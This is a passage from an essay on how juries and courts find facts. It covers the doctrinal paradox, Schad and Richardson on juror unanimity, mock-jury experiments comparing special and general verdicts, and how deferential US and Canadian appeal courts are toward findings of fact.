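A good voting rule should produce group judgments that are rational in the same three ways. List and Pettit add three further conditions. *Universal domain* requires the rule to work for every possible combination of rational individual opinions. *Anonymity* requires that it not matter who holds which opinion. *Systematicity* requires the group's judgment on each statement to depend only on what people think of that statement, and in the same way for every statement. They prove that no rule meets all these requirements.

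The landlord's three jurors show why. A and B accept "duty," A and C accept "breach," and B and C accept "not both." Each statement has two supporters out of three, so anonymity and systematicity require the group to accept all three or reject all three, whether its rule requires a majority, unanimity or anything else. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness forces it to accept "no duty," "no breach" and "both duty and breach," which is also a contradiction. The full proof covers groups of two or more.

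Every workable method gives up at least one of the listed conditions. Premise-based voting gives up systematicity, because the group ignores what its members think about liability. Conclusion-based voting gives up completeness, because the group decides who wins without settling why. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) suggests this may be good enough in law. Letting a single judge decide gives up anonymity. Requiring unanimity on every statement also gives up completeness, as when a jury deadlocks.

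A threshold short of unanimity can prevent contradictions, but not deadlock. List and Pettit cite a result that a group voting on *k* statements, counting each statement and its opposite as one, never contradicts itself if it accepts only statements that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. For three elements plus liability, that is more than three-quarters. California's nine out of twelve is exactly three-quarters, so it is just too low. If a different group of three jurors rejects each element, nine jurors support each element, but nine also reject the claim.

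Deliberation may bring opinions closer together, which would make the problematic combinations less common. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) says it is unclear whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice. The theorem shows that no rule of this kind is safe for every group, but it doesn't show that problems are common.

List and Pettit also point out that nothing marks some statements as premises and others as conclusions. A person may be surer about liability than about any of the elements and revise her view of the elements to fit. Courts avoid this difficulty by treating the elements listed in the law as the premises, which requires someone to have written that list beforehand.

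### Agreeing on the crime but not on how it happened

Jurors can also agree on a conclusion but disagree about the reasons for it. Suppose half of the cyclist's jury thinks the driver was careless because the van was speeding, and the other half thinks the van was within the limit but the driver was looking at a phone. If the verdict form contains only the question "Was the driver negligent?", they all answer yes. If it has a separate question for each kind of carelessness, neither gets enough votes, and the driver wins. Separate questions hurt the plaintiff here because either kind of carelessness is enough to prove negligence.

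When a criminal verdict must be unanimous, jurors must all agree on each element of the crime, but they can disagree about the means of committing it. Justice Scalia gave an example in *Schad v. Arizona* (1991). Investigators find a woman dead after a house fire, and strong evidence shows that the defendant meant to kill her. Six jurors think he strangled her and started the fire by accident as he fled. The other six think he left her unconscious and set the fire to kill her. Scalia thought it would be absurd to let him go free because the jurors disagreed about how he killed her.

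In 1978 a highway worker in Arizona found the body of Lorimer Grove, who was 74 and had been strangled. Police later stopped Edward Schad in Grove's Cadillac. The prosecutor argued that Schad had either planned the killing or killed Grove during a robbery, and Arizona treated both as first-degree murder. The judge did not require the jurors to agree on which it was. They convicted Schad, and he was sentenced to death.

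The Supreme Court upheld the conviction five to four. Justice Souter, writing for four justices, said that deciding which facts are elements and which are only means involves "value choices" that belong mainly to legislatures. The Constitution sets some limits, so a state could not create an offense called "Crime" and let jurors convict by combining findings of embezzlement, reckless driving and littering. To decide whether Arizona had gone too far, Souter looked at history, the practice of other states, and whether people could reasonably regard the two kinds of murder as equally blameworthy.

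Scalia cast the fifth vote but relied on history alone. He objected that equal blame isn't enough, since no court would let jurors convict someone of assaulting either one person on Tuesday or another on Wednesday. Justice White, in dissent, pointed out that killing during a robbery requires no intent to kill, while planned murder requires no robbery. Apart from the killing itself, no more than six jurors may have accepted any single element of the crime.

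Eight years later, in *Richardson v. United States* (1999), the Court reached the opposite result under a federal drug law that punishes people who run a criminal enterprise through a "continuing series of violations." Six justices held that each violation was an element, so jurors must agree on the same three. If the violations were only means, jurors would have to agree that the defendant had committed at least three, but not which three. The majority relied on the statute's wording, tradition, and the risk of unfairness.

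Legislatures often don't make clear which facts they intend to be elements. *Alternative Elements* observes that federal statutes in particular often list several kinds of prohibited conduct without indicating whether they are separate crimes or different ways of committing one. Judges then have to decide, sometimes in the middle of a trial. *Alternative Theories of the Crime* (2023) recounts that when jurors trying the accounting firm Arthur Andersen asked what they had to agree on, the judge told them they had to agree that at least one employee had corruptly persuaded others to destroy documents, but not on which employee.

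Better fact-finding would not remove the need for these decisions. Even if jurors could say exactly how sure they were of each finding and how the findings were related, a court would still have to decide whether a claim succeeds when each part is 70 percent likely but the whole is only 49 percent likely. It would also have to decide whether a defendant must pay when eight of twelve jurors believe the claim, and whether to convict when six jurors find a planned murder and six find a killing during a robbery. Each choice makes some mistakes more likely and others less likely, and so favors one side. California's rule on majorities helps plaintiffs and Ohio's helps defendants, and evidence about an accident could not show which state is right.

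## Whether separate questions keep preferred outcomes out of the findings

Judge Frank expected special verdicts to weaken prejudice. If they do, jurors' answers should depend more on the evidence and less on the result they want. Researchers have tested this with mock juries, in which volunteers decide an invented case. In these experiments, the form of the verdict often changed who won, but there is little sign that it made the answers more accurate or less biased.

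### The maid and the missing jewelry

Burd, Hans, Phalen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Decisions?*, compared the forms directly. In their case, a man implies that his maid stole an expensive piece of jewelry, which later turns up in his house. The maid sues him for defamation, the legal claim for damage to someone's reputation, because he repeated his suspicions to a country club manager who was thinking of hiring her.

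In the first experiment, 267 people read a summary of the case online and decided it alone, using one of four forms assigned at random. One group gave only a general verdict. Two groups gave a general verdict and wrote down the support for each side, one group before deciding and the other after. The remaining 71 people answered four questions and never said who should win. The maid won only if a juror answered yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth.

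| Question | Answers favoring the maid |
|---|---|
| Did she prove that he made a defamatory statement against her? | 48 of 71 (68%) |
| Did she prove that the statement injured her? | 48 of 71 (68%) |
| Did she prove malice, or reckless disregard for her interests? | 35 of 71 (49%) |
| Did he prove that the statement was true? | 59 of 71 (83%) |
| All four together | 27 of 71 (38%) |

In the other three groups combined, about 76 percent found for the maid, compared with 38 percent in the special verdict group. Burd and colleagues report that the odds of finding for her were 12.94 times as high with a plain general verdict as with a special verdict, 11.94 times as high with reasons afterwards and 4.78 times as high with reasons first. These odds ratios come from a statistical model that adjusts for people's impressions of the two sides, which people reported only after deciding the case.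 Without the adjustment, the combined odds ratio is about 5, which is still a large effect.

If the four answers had been independent, only about 19 percent of the special verdict group would have met all four conditions (0.68 × 0.68 × 0.49 × 0.83), but twice as many did. Some jurors may have decided who should win and filled in the form to match. But much of this clustering is logical, because someone who thinks the man made no defamatory statement can hardly say that the statement injured her. Of the 23 people who answered no to the first question, 19 also answered no to the next two. Of the 48 who answered yes, 44 found an injury, 34 of those also found malice or recklessness, and 27 of those rejected his claim that the statement was true.

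The malice question probably explains more of the gap between the forms. Only 49 percent of the people asked it thought the maid had proved malice or recklessness, which she had to prove to win. Yet about three-quarters of those who gave a general verdict found for her. Random assignment should have made the groups similar, so many general-verdict jurors probably found for her without being sure of malice, or without thinking about it.

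Reid Hastie and colleagues found something similar in an experiment on punitive damages reviewed by Greene and Bornstein (2000). They showed mock juries four cases in which real judges had concluded that such damages were not justified. Of the juries that reached a decision, 67 percent decided that the damages were justified. They went wrong partly because they did not consider every condition the law required. The jurors' median score for remembering the legal instructions was 5 percent.

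This suggests that separate questions make jurors follow the law more closely. But asking about "malice" might make them too strict, since the word sounds like hatred and they may overlook that recklessness is enough. The experiment can't show which is true, because nobody knows the right verdict in an invented case designed to be close. Burd and colleagues worry that special verdicts are unfair to plaintiffs, but they also suggest that such a case should divide jurors about evenly. By that measure, the special verdict did better, since 38 percent is closer to half than 76 percent is. However, an even split is a poor measure, because jurors who all weigh close evidence well might still all reach the same verdict.

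The fourth question may also have confused some people, because answering yes to it helps the defendant. Six people answered yes to all four questions, and some of them may have intended the maid to win. Even if all six did, her share would rise only to 46 percent.

None of the four questions is purely factual. "Defamatory" and "malice" are legal terms, and jurors had to apply them to the evidence. The experiment therefore compares judging a claim element by element with judging it as a whole. It does not test a form that leaves every legal conclusion to the judge.

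### Forty-nine juries on Zoom

The second experiment added deliberation. Groups met on Zoom, listened to a 75-minute recording of a fuller version of the trial, and discussed it. Burd and colleagues report 292 participants, but after exclusions they analyzed 220 people in 49 juries, or four to five jurors each. Some juries gave a general verdict. The others answered the same four questions and, like Spanish juries, recorded their votes, evidence and reasons for each answer.

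| Form | Maid won | Defendant won | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| General verdict (22 juries) | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Four questions with reasons (27 juries) | 2 | 25 | Not possible |

Before deliberating, 43 percent of the jurors in the general-verdict groups and 48 percent of those in the groups that would answer questions favored the defendant. After deliberating, 41 percent of the general-verdict juries and 93 percent of the juries that answered questions found for him.

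That contrast exaggerates the effect of the questions, because the two kinds of jury also followed different voting rules. Juries giving a general verdict had to agree unanimously within 30 minutes, while juries answering separate questions could decide each answer by majority and so could not deadlock. Fewer than a third of the jurors favored the maid before deliberation, and many were undecided. The defendant would probably have won most of the verdicts under majority voting even without the questions.

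Among juries that reached a verdict, the maid won 5 of 14 general verdicts and 2 of 27 special ones. Burd and colleagues report a significant difference (p = 0.04), but their 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.01 to 1.13, which includes 1, the value for no effect. With so few juries, the second experiment is weaker evidence than the first.

Some juries also had trouble with the form, which told them to stop if they answered no to the first question. Only ten juries answered yes, but fourteen answered the fourth question, so at least four continued when they should have stopped. Jurors who answered the questions were still more confident in their verdicts than jurors who gave a general verdict.

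Burd and colleagues think the questions kept jurors from judging the case as a whole. They say jurors probably did not realize what their answers would lead to, so they could not steer the result toward the side they favored. This is possible, but the forms in both experiments told jurors to award damages if they had answered yes three times and then no, so an attentive juror could have worked out which answers the maid needed. The researchers did not ask jurors which verdict they thought they had returned, but recommend that future experiments do so.

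The researchers had also hoped to learn whether the form reduces racial bias. The first experiment called the maid either Latoya Jackson or Jennifer Becker, but 118 of the 267 participants, or 44 percent, failed a question about her race. The researchers kept them in the analysis and report that accounting for this did not change the results. In the second experiment, they added photographs, called her either Ana Velasquez or Jennifer Becker, and excluded 37 people who failed the check.

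Neither experiment found that race or ethnicity affected who won. The only difference in money was the opposite of what was predicted. Before deliberation, jurors proposed about two and a half times as much for Velasquez as for Becker. The experiments therefore did not test Frank's claim about prejudice, because there was no bias against minority plaintiffs for either form to remove.

### Earlier and later studies

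The maid's case came from Wiggins and Breckler (1990), whose mock jurors watched a video of the trial and found for the plaintiff about equally often with general and special verdicts. Those who used the special verdict awarded more in compensation, whereas Burd and colleagues found no reliable difference in damages. In the 1990 version the maid brought two claims. Burd and colleagues repeat a suggestion from the original study that the extra questions may have hurt the plaintiff while the second claim hurt the defendant, so that the two effects canceled out. The suggestion fits the results, but nobody has tested it by varying the number of claims.

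Heuer and Penrod (1994), in *Trial Complexity*, studied real trials in state and federal courts and found that jurors who had used special verdict forms were more likely to feel that they had reached the correct decision. But the researchers randomized whether jurors could take notes and ask questions, not which verdict form they used, so judges may have chosen special verdicts for trials that differed in other ways. The jurors on Zoom were also more confident after answering questions, and nobody knows whether their verdicts were better.

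Separate questions may help jurors with the law. Nepveu reports that jurors in several studies correctly recalled about 75 percent of the facts of a case but only about half of the judge's instructions. Deliberation tended to correct mistakes about the facts but reinforce mistakes about the instructions. A form that lists the elements might therefore help jurors most with applying the law, which special verdicts were meant to take away from them.

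Sood tested this in criminal cases, in experiments published as *Verdict Format on Trial* in the Vanderbilt Law Review (2026). As in her survey, the special verdict still let jurors decide guilt. According to Burd and colleagues' summary of the first experiment, jurors who answered the questions acquitted more often but did not understand the law any better. This partly matches what most of the lawyers in Sood's survey had predicted, though many of them also expected better understanding.

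Her second experiment concerned a mercy killing, where sympathy might lead jurors to acquit. Jurors given a general verdict form were more likely than those given a special verdict form to convict the defendant of a lesser crime, but only when he was a White or Black Christian, not when he was Muslim. Burd and colleagues take this to mean that special verdicts may lead to leniency for some defendants but not for others. If so, a reform meant to reduce bias could increase differences in how defendants are treated.

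The verdict form can change the result, but how it does so varies from case to case. Most civil litigators seem to know this. In a survey by Sood that Burd and colleagues cite, 65 percent of plaintiffs' lawyers and 59 percent of defense lawyers said that the side a special verdict helps depends on the case.

There may be no neutral form to use as a baseline either. Hastie, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Five Methods of Instructing the Jury*, cites experiments by economists which found that the order in which a group makes its decisions strongly affects the outcome. He adds that nobody had shown one order to be worse than another.

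### How a conclusion changes the facts

Frank pictured a juror who knows which side an answer will help and deliberately slants it. Psychologists have found that jurors also slant their answers without noticing. The legal scholar Dan Simon calls the process coherence-based reasoning. In *A Third View of the Black Box* (2004), he argues that facts lead people toward a conclusion, and that the emerging conclusion changes how they see the facts. As one side begins to look stronger, the evidence for it seems better and the evidence against it worse, until a hard case seems easy to decide.

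Simon and the psychologist Keith Holyoak had tested this in experiments published in 1999. In the case they used, an investor posts a message on an internet bulletin board blaming a software company's troubles on a faulty product. The share price collapses and the company sues for libel. Participants judged several separate points, such as whether the message was true, whether it caused the collapse, and whether a bulletin board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. When they considered these points before deciding the case, their views on one did little to predict their views on another. By the time they reached a verdict, their views on all the points had shifted to support it.

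Information about the investor's character could also change their answers on the other points, even though his decency has no logical bearing on whether a bulletin board resembles a newspaper. That comparison is close to a question of law, and the cause of the collapse is a question of fact, so the drive toward coherence affected both kinds of question.

This is a serious problem for special verdicts because jurors usually see the form at the end of the trial. In the case of the cyclist and the van, a juror who has come to think the driver was reckless may sincerely remember the witness who said 38 mph as the more impressive one, and so write "38" on the form. She has answered a purely factual question honestly, and hiding the legal consequences from her at that stage would make no difference.

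Carlson and Russo (2001) tracked the change as it happened by giving mock jurors evidence piece by piece and asking after each piece which side it favored and which side was ahead. They compared these ratings with those of people who had no leader to favor. Jurors interpreted new evidence as supporting whichever side they already thought was winning, an effect called predecisional distortion. It occurred in civil and criminal cases, grew as jurors became more confident, and persisted when the instructions warned them against it.

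Memory can shift in the same direction. Pennington and Hastie, who developed the theory that jurors understand a trial by building a story from it, found that mock jurors sometimes remembered evidence that nobody had presented if it fitted their story. In one of their experiments, all the mock jurors received the same evidence, but 78 percent convicted when only the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events, compared with 31 percent when only the defense's did.

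These effects can occur even when a juror doesn't care at the start who wins. When people do care, and this affects their judgment, psychologists call it motivated cognition. In *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues showed 202 Americans the same video of police breaking up a demonstration. Half were told that the protesters were outside an abortion clinic, and half that they were outside a military recruitment center, objecting to the ban on openly gay soldiers. Viewers then decided whether the protesters had blocked or threatened anyone. Their answers depended on whether they sympathized with the cause, and people with opposite values switched positions when the cause changed. A special verdict reserves this sort of question for jurors, and the viewers disagreed about it despite having strong evidence in the video.

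Sood has found the same tendency when people apply a legal rule. In a 2015 study, she asked participants to decide, as judges, whether to admit drugs that the police had found in an illegal search. An exception lets a court admit such evidence if the police would have found it anyway. Participants were more willing to apply the exception when the defendant had sold heroin to high school students than when he had sold marijuana to cancer patients, although the seriousness of the crime has nothing to do with what the police would have found. In an earlier study with John Darley, people who disapproved of harmless but offensive conduct reported more harm in it after learning that the law could punish only harmful acts. The requirement of harm therefore gave them a reason to find it.

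Jurors also respond to the evidence. *A Jury of One* draws on a survey of about 3,500 jurors in criminal trials in four large urban courts. The stronger the evidence against the defendant, the more likely jurors were to vote guilty on the first ballot, whether the jurors or the judge rated its strength. The survey also covered jurors' views on the fairness of the law and the harshness of a conviction. Coherence and motivation probably matter most in close cases, which are also the cases where the parties are most likely to fight over the verdict form.

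### Keeping the stakes from jurors

Some experiments support Frank more directly. Greene and Bornstein describe research showing that mock jurors are more likely to hold a defendant liable when the plaintiff's injury is severe, although severity is not evidence of who caused the injury. The effect almost disappeared when the jurors had no power to award damages. Jurors who could award damages had apparently been finding liability in order to compensate the plaintiff or punish the defendant.

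A special verdict does not normally create those conditions. Jurors in a real trial know their answers will decide whether an injured person gets money, even if they cannot tell what effect each answer has, and they usually set the amount themselves. Splitting the work between different people would come closer to the experiment. In other studies that Greene and Bornstein review, mock jurors were told that liability was already settled and had only to set damages. They mostly kept compensatory and punitive damages separate, and the defendant's bad conduct raised only the punitive award.

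Jurors also guess at what courts don't tell them. In one study, 20 percent of mock jurors said they had considered the plaintiff's legal fees when setting damages, and 12 percent mentioned taxes. American judges traditionally don't tell jurors that the law automatically triples damages in private antitrust cases. *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences* (Diamond and Casper, 1992) examined this practice, which is meant to keep jurors from cutting their awards to cancel out the tripling. But jurors who don't know about the tripling may add something to punish the company, and the court will then triple that too. Greene and Bornstein expect such secrecy to make awards vary more from one jury to another.

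### Why the same probability can give different verdicts

Jurors can also agree on how likely a fact is and still disagree about whether to find it. The psychologist Gary Wells showed this in 1992 with a case in which a bus kills a woman's dog and she can't tell which of two companies owned the bus. In one version, the Blue Bus Company runs 80 percent of the buses on that road. In another, an attendant who is right 80 percent of the time recorded a blue bus there just before the accident. People in both versions put the chance that a blue bus was responsible at about 80 percent, well above the civil standard of proof. Yet far more people held the Blue Bus Company liable based on the attendant's record than on the traffic figures. Researchers call this the Wells effect.

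Wells proposed that people want evidence whose truth depends on what happened. If the bus was gray, the attendant was mistaken, but the company still runs 80 percent of the traffic. Jurors may also think it unfair to make a company pay for every unexplained accident just because it is large. That is a judgment about when it is right to hold someone responsible, and it can affect a juror's answer to a plainly factual question like "Did a blue bus hit the dog?" An AI fact-finder that reported only "80 percent" would leave out the information most of these people based their decision on.

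The gap between belief and verdict also appears in criminal cases, where the standard of proof is higher. *3D-printed models in the courtroom*, a study of how jurors respond to models of human bones, recorded the deliberations of four mock juries with thirteen jurors in total. Ten jurors said they thought the defendant was guilty, but four of those ten still joined in acquitting her. One of the four explained that the defendant "probably did do it" but that the evidence was not enough. The sample is tiny, but these four jurors kept their belief about what happened separate from their verdict without a special verdict form.

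### Reasons before and after the decision

If jurors' conclusions shape their findings, requiring them to give reasons might help. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2009), a panel of the European Court of Human Rights held that a murder trial had been unfair because the jury did not adequately explain its verdict. The court's Grand Chamber upheld the result in 2010 but said juries need not give reasons if other safeguards let the accused understand the verdict.

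In *Reasoned Verdicts*, Burd and Hans (2018) doubt that giving reasons improves the decision itself. Some psychological research suggests that people often decide first and find reasons afterwards, in which case the reasons will carry the same bias as the decision. The reasons can also be too brief to reveal much, as when one Spanish jury explained an acquittal with the single word "witnesses."

Giving reasons may reduce bias only if the reasons are written before the decision. Liu (2018) ran an experiment with judges in China, using cases designed to provoke feelings about the accused. Judges who wrote their reasons before deciding were much less influenced by those feelings than judges who did not. Writing reasons after the decision did not reduce that influence. Most countries that require jurors to give reasons ask for them after the vote. This may be good enough for an appeal court,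 but it is the wrong order if the aim is to reduce bias.

Liu's result may not carry over to juries, because judges have legal training and practice in writing reasons. In the first experiment on the maid's case, lay people who wrote down the support for each side before giving a general verdict still mostly found for her. Burd and colleagues treat these verdicts as comparable to those of people who wrote reasons afterwards. But the case aroused very little emotion in any of the groups, so there was little emotional influence for people to reduce by writing reasons first.

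## How much appeal courts defer

An appeal court may have to accept a finding it disagrees with. The standard of review determines how much the court must defer. American federal courts use several standards, depending on who made the original decision and what kind of decision it was.

Suppose the van that hit the cyclist was delivering mail for the U.S. Postal Service. Because the cyclist is suing the federal government, a judge tries the case without a jury. The judge believes the witness who said 38 mph and finds the driver careless. On appeal, three judges read the transcript and think 29 mph is more likely, at about 55 percent.

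### One finding under five standards

The last two columns show what would happen to the finding of 38 mph if each standard applied to it.

| Standard | Usual subject | What it takes to reverse | Appeal judges think 29 somewhat likelier | Appeal judges are firmly convinced it was 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De novo | Rulings of law | The appeal judges disagree | Reverse | Reverse |
| Clear error | A trial judge's findings of fact | A firm conviction that the judge made a mistake | Uphold | Reverse |
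| Abuse of discretion | Choices the law leaves to the trial judge | An unreasonable choice, or one that rests on a legal or clear factual error | Uphold | Reverse if the choice depended on the speed |
| Substantial evidence | A government agency's findings of fact | No reasonable person could make the finding on this record | Uphold | Usually uphold |
| Review of a civil jury | A jury's findings of fact | No reasonable jury could make the finding on this evidence | Uphold | Usually uphold |

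An appeal court can reverse a ruling over mild disagreement only under de novo review. Courts mostly reserve this for questions of law, such as whether the trial judge misunderstood what "reasonable care" means. They would not use it for a question of fact, such as how fast the van was going.

The trial judge's finding of 38 mph comes under Rule 52(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which forbids an appeal court to set aside findings of fact unless they are "clearly erroneous." The test has no official percentage, but 55 percent is clearly too low. The cyclist therefore keeps the award, although all three appeal judges think the van was probably within the limit. In a real case, *Alar v. United States*, a passenger whose car had collided with a government mail truck in Queens asked a federal appeals court to review sharply disputed testimony about the accident. The judges rejected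 the appeal, calling it "obviously foredoomed to failure."

The U.S. Supreme Court explained the clear-error standard in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985). A committee of four men and one woman chose a 24-year-old man with a new degree in physical education as recreation director of a North Carolina city. They passed over a 39-year-old schoolteacher, the only woman among the eight applicants. The trial judge found that she was better qualified, since the job covered much more than sport, and that the city had rejected her because of her sex. The appeal court read the same record, decided that the job was mainly about athletics, and reversed.

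The Supreme Court found both readings plausible and said it would have been inclined to uphold either one if a trial judge had chosen it, so the trial judge's finding stood. The Court also addressed a situation almost exactly like the one with the van, in which a judge believes one of two witnesses who each tell a coherent and plausible story that no outside evidence contradicts. It said that this choice "can virtually never be clear error."

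So appeal courts can uphold opposite findings on the same question. The Court accepted this in *Cooper v. Harris* (2017), a dispute over voting districts, saying that a state court's findings might be one plausible view of the evidence and a federal trial court's findings another. If a second cyclist hurt in the same collision had a separate trial, and that judge believed the other witness, an appeal court could uphold a finding of 38 mph in one case and 29 mph in the other.

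A trial judge can't put a finding beyond review just by saying that it depends on a witness's credibility. If the van's data recorder showed 29 mph, and nobody gave a good reason to doubt it, the appeal judges could be firmly convinced that the witness was wrong, and reverse the finding.

The substantial evidence standard would apply if a government agency had held its own hearing and fined the van's owner for speeding. The court would ask whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence as enough to support the finding, and one believable eyewitness is normally enough. In theory, this standard is more deferential than clear-error review, because judges who are convinced that a finding is wrong must still uphold it if a reasonable person could have made it. The difference is hard to detect in practice. When the Supreme Court compared the two standards in *Dickinson v. Zurko* (1999),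 it could not find a case in which a reviewing court had conceded that the choice between them would have changed the result.

The abuse-of-discretion standard applies to decisions for which the law allows a range of acceptable answers, such as whether to penalize a lawyer for filing baseless papers. *Not Shaken, Not Stirred* discusses a 1990 case about such penalties, in which the Supreme Court called this standard "indistinguishable" from clear error. Suppose the trial judge had fined the government's lawyer for denying that the van was speeding. The appeal court would probably cancel the fine, because a witness had put the speed at 29 mph, which supported the denial. It would still uphold the finding that the van was going 38 mph.

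Appeal courts defer most to juries. If a private company had owned the van and a federal jury had found for the cyclist, the Seventh Amendment to the Constitution would forbid any federal court to re-examine the jury's findings except as the old common law allowed. The appeal judges would have to assume that the jurors believed the cyclist's witness, and ask only whether any reasonable jury could have reached the verdict. They could consider that question only if the driver's lawyer had raised it with the trial judge at the right times. The trial judge has more freedom and may order a new trial when a verdict goes against the clear weight of the evidence.

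### Whether the reasons for deference hold up

Courts defer partly because the trial judge saw the witnesses. In *Anderson*, the Supreme Court relied on the "variations in demeanor and tone of voice" that only someone in the courtroom can notice. In *All Mixed Up About Mixed Questions* (2005), the appellate lawyer Warner lists such signs as eye-twitches, sweaty brows and pregnant pauses. But people are poor at using these signs to detect lies. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo pooled experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether speakers were lying. The participants were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and were more accurate with lies they could hear than with lies they could only see. Trial judges may do better, because witnesses in court face cross-examination and more serious consequences, but being in the room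 probably helps less than courts assume.

Trial judges lose this advantage when the evidence consists of documents. Judge Frank, the advocate of special verdicts, concluded in 1950 that appeal courts could decide the facts for themselves in such cases, and several courts followed him. The Supreme Court rejected the idea in *Anderson* because Rule 52(a) contains no such exception. The rule's present wording, reproduced in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), expressly covers findings "based on oral or other evidence." So if the only evidence of the van's speed were a dashcam film, the appeal judges would have to defer to the trial judge's interpretation of it, even though they could watch the same film. Warner thought in 2005 that video of the trial itself was also starting to weaken the argument for deferring to trial judges because they see the witnesses, although recordings were still far from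 being as good as attendance.

Experience is a better reason for deference in a case about documents. The Court reasoned in *Anderson* that trial judges become expert at finding facts because they do it constantly. However, they rarely learn whether a finding was correct, which limits what practice can teach them. Experience also can't explain deference to jurors, most of whom have never decided a case before. The trial judge in *Anderson* had announced the result and then asked the winning side's lawyer to draft detailed findings. The Supreme Court disliked judges copying such drafts, but said that even copied findings get the usual deference.

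Appeal judges may have advantages of their own. In *The Narrowing Scope of Appellate Review*, the Canadian law professor Jurtas (2006) points out that a trial judge hears the evidence once, in the order the lawyers present it, while appeal judges with a full transcript can move back and forth through it. This may help them avoid some mistakes, perhaps including the bias that Carlson and Russo found in mock jurors toward the side that is ahead early on. But appeal judges know from the start who won at trial, which could bias them too.

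The argument that deference saves judicial resources does not depend on who can judge a witness better. The Supreme Court expected a second round of fact-finding to improve accuracy only negligibly, "at a huge cost in diversion of judicial resources." It gave no figures, and Jurtas notes that there is little hard evidence about what unrestricted appeals would do. The strength of the argument depends more on the length of the record than on whether it consists of testimony, paper or film. Three appeal judges could quickly watch ten seconds of dashcam footage, but rereading two years of company emails would take them much longer.

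Finality also matters, whatever form the evidence takes. The parties have already put their money and effort into persuading one judge, and in *Anderson* the Court thought it too much to make them persuade three more. Easy appeals would also favor whichever side could afford to fight twice. Jurtas describes an extreme form of deference in his own household, where neither parent ever overturns the other's decision on their daughters' requests. This is quick and predictable, but he suspects that the girls choose which parent to ask, and now and then one parent has to uphold a bad decision by the other. Strong deference in court likewise makes the choice of trial judge matter more.

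Finality alone would justify having no appeals, even on questions of law. It supports deference on facts in particular because a wrong finding about one van, unlike a wrong statement of the law, mostly harms the people in that case. Cost and finality are therefore the best defense of deference when the evidence is all documents or video. But they only justify tolerating a mistaken finding, and don't give the losing side any reason to think the finding is correct.

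### Facts that decide constitutional rights

Some mistakes seem too serious to tolerate for the sake of lower costs and finality. In May 1970 *Consumer Reports* reviewed a loudspeaker, the Bose 901, and wrote that instruments heard through it "tended to wander about the room." Bose sued, and the trial judge classed the company as a public figure. Bose therefore had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the magazine had published a false statement with actual malice, meaning that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

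After a 19-day trial without a jury, the judge found that Arnold Seligson, the engineer who had supervised the test, had heard the sound move only along the wall between the speakers. Seligson insisted that this was what "about the room" meant. The judge did not believe that an intelligent man could understand the words that way, and concluded that Seligson had known the sentence was inaccurate when it was published. A second judge awarded Bose about $115,000.

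In *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that appeal judges must decide for themselves whether the evidence proves actual malice. In this case that depended on what Seligson knew in 1970, which looks like a question of fact, and the trial judge had watched him testify for almost six days. The Court accepted that Seligson had heard the sound along the wall and that his explanation was not believable. But it ruled against Bose because disbelieving a witness does not normally prove the opposite of what he said. Seligson might have picked a poor word when he wrote his report and refused to admit it years later.

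The Court gave two main reasons for this exception. Judges work out what "reckless disregard" means by applying it to one case after another, so they cannot leave its application to others. And a fact-finder who dislikes what a speaker said may be too ready to find malice, which would discourage other people from speaking. The Court wrote that some largely factual questions have stakes "too great to entrust them finally to the judgment of the trier of fact." For the same reason, the exception applies to jury verdicts, despite the Seventh Amendment.

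The exception covers only the evidence that bears on the constitutional question. Suppose a mayor had been driving the van and sued a newspaper for reporting a speed of 60 mph. The appeal court would defer to the trial judge's finding about how fast the mayor drove, but would decide for itself whether the evidence proved that the reporter knew the reported speed was wrong. It would still give weight to the trial judge's impression of the reporter as a witness. Independent review doesn't always help the press. In 1989 the Supreme Court read the whole record of a libel case against an Ohio newspaper and agreed that the paper had acted with actual malice.

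*Bose* and *Anderson*, decided a year apart, illustrate the inconsistency Thornburg found in how courts treat questions about state of mind. The difference between the two decisions is easier to explain by the importance of free speech and the danger of a biased fact-finder than by the kind of fact. Bias is a danger in discrimination cases too, and Zobrosky argued in the *Indiana Law Journal* that clear-error review works well for most cases but is inadequate for constitutional ones.

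### Canada's "palpable and overriding error"

Canadian appeal courts overturn a finding of fact only if the trial judge made a palpable and overriding error. Riverview Legal's *Palpable and Overriding Error of Fact* quotes an Ontario judgment that defines this as an error that is plain to see and that affected the result. The leading case is *Housen v Nikolaisen* (2002), in which a passenger hurt on a rural road blamed the municipality for failing to put up warning signs. The trial judge held the municipality partly liable. An appeal court overturned that decision, but the Supreme Court of Canada restored it by five votes to four. The majority also rejected the test of whether the facts could reasonably support the judge's inference, and called its own test stricter in a passage that Nova Scotia Courts later quoted.

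A Canadian appeal court, like an American one, would uphold the finding of 38 mph even if it thought 29 somewhat more likely. If a data recorder showed 29, the error would be palpable. It might still not be overriding, because the trial judge could have found that even 29 was careless in such heavy rain. American courts usually reach the same result by applying a separate rule for harmless errors, which they ignore.

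In *Société des casinos du Québec inc. v. Association des cadres* (2024), the Supreme Court of Canada took a different approach to constitutional challenges that begin before a tribunal. Quebec's Labour Code excludes managers from its collective bargaining system. An association of first-level casino managers argued before the province's labor tribunal that the exclusion violated their freedom of association, and the tribunal agreed. The higher courts disagreed with one another until the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion.

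All seven judges agreed that courts must defer to a tribunal only on pure findings of fact that can be separated from the constitutional analysis. They decided afresh whether the exclusion "substantially interfered" with the managers' freedom, because that was a mixed question of fact and law. They reasoned that answering it partly defines the constitutional standard, which needs one final answer, while pure facts vary from case to case. In *Standard of Review, Regulation of Positive/Negative Rights and Remedial Jurisdiction* (Administrative Law Matters), the legal scholar Paul Daly describes the findings that receive deference as the "who, what, when, where and why" of a case. He is skeptical of the distinction between fact and law but accepts that Canadian courts must now use it here.

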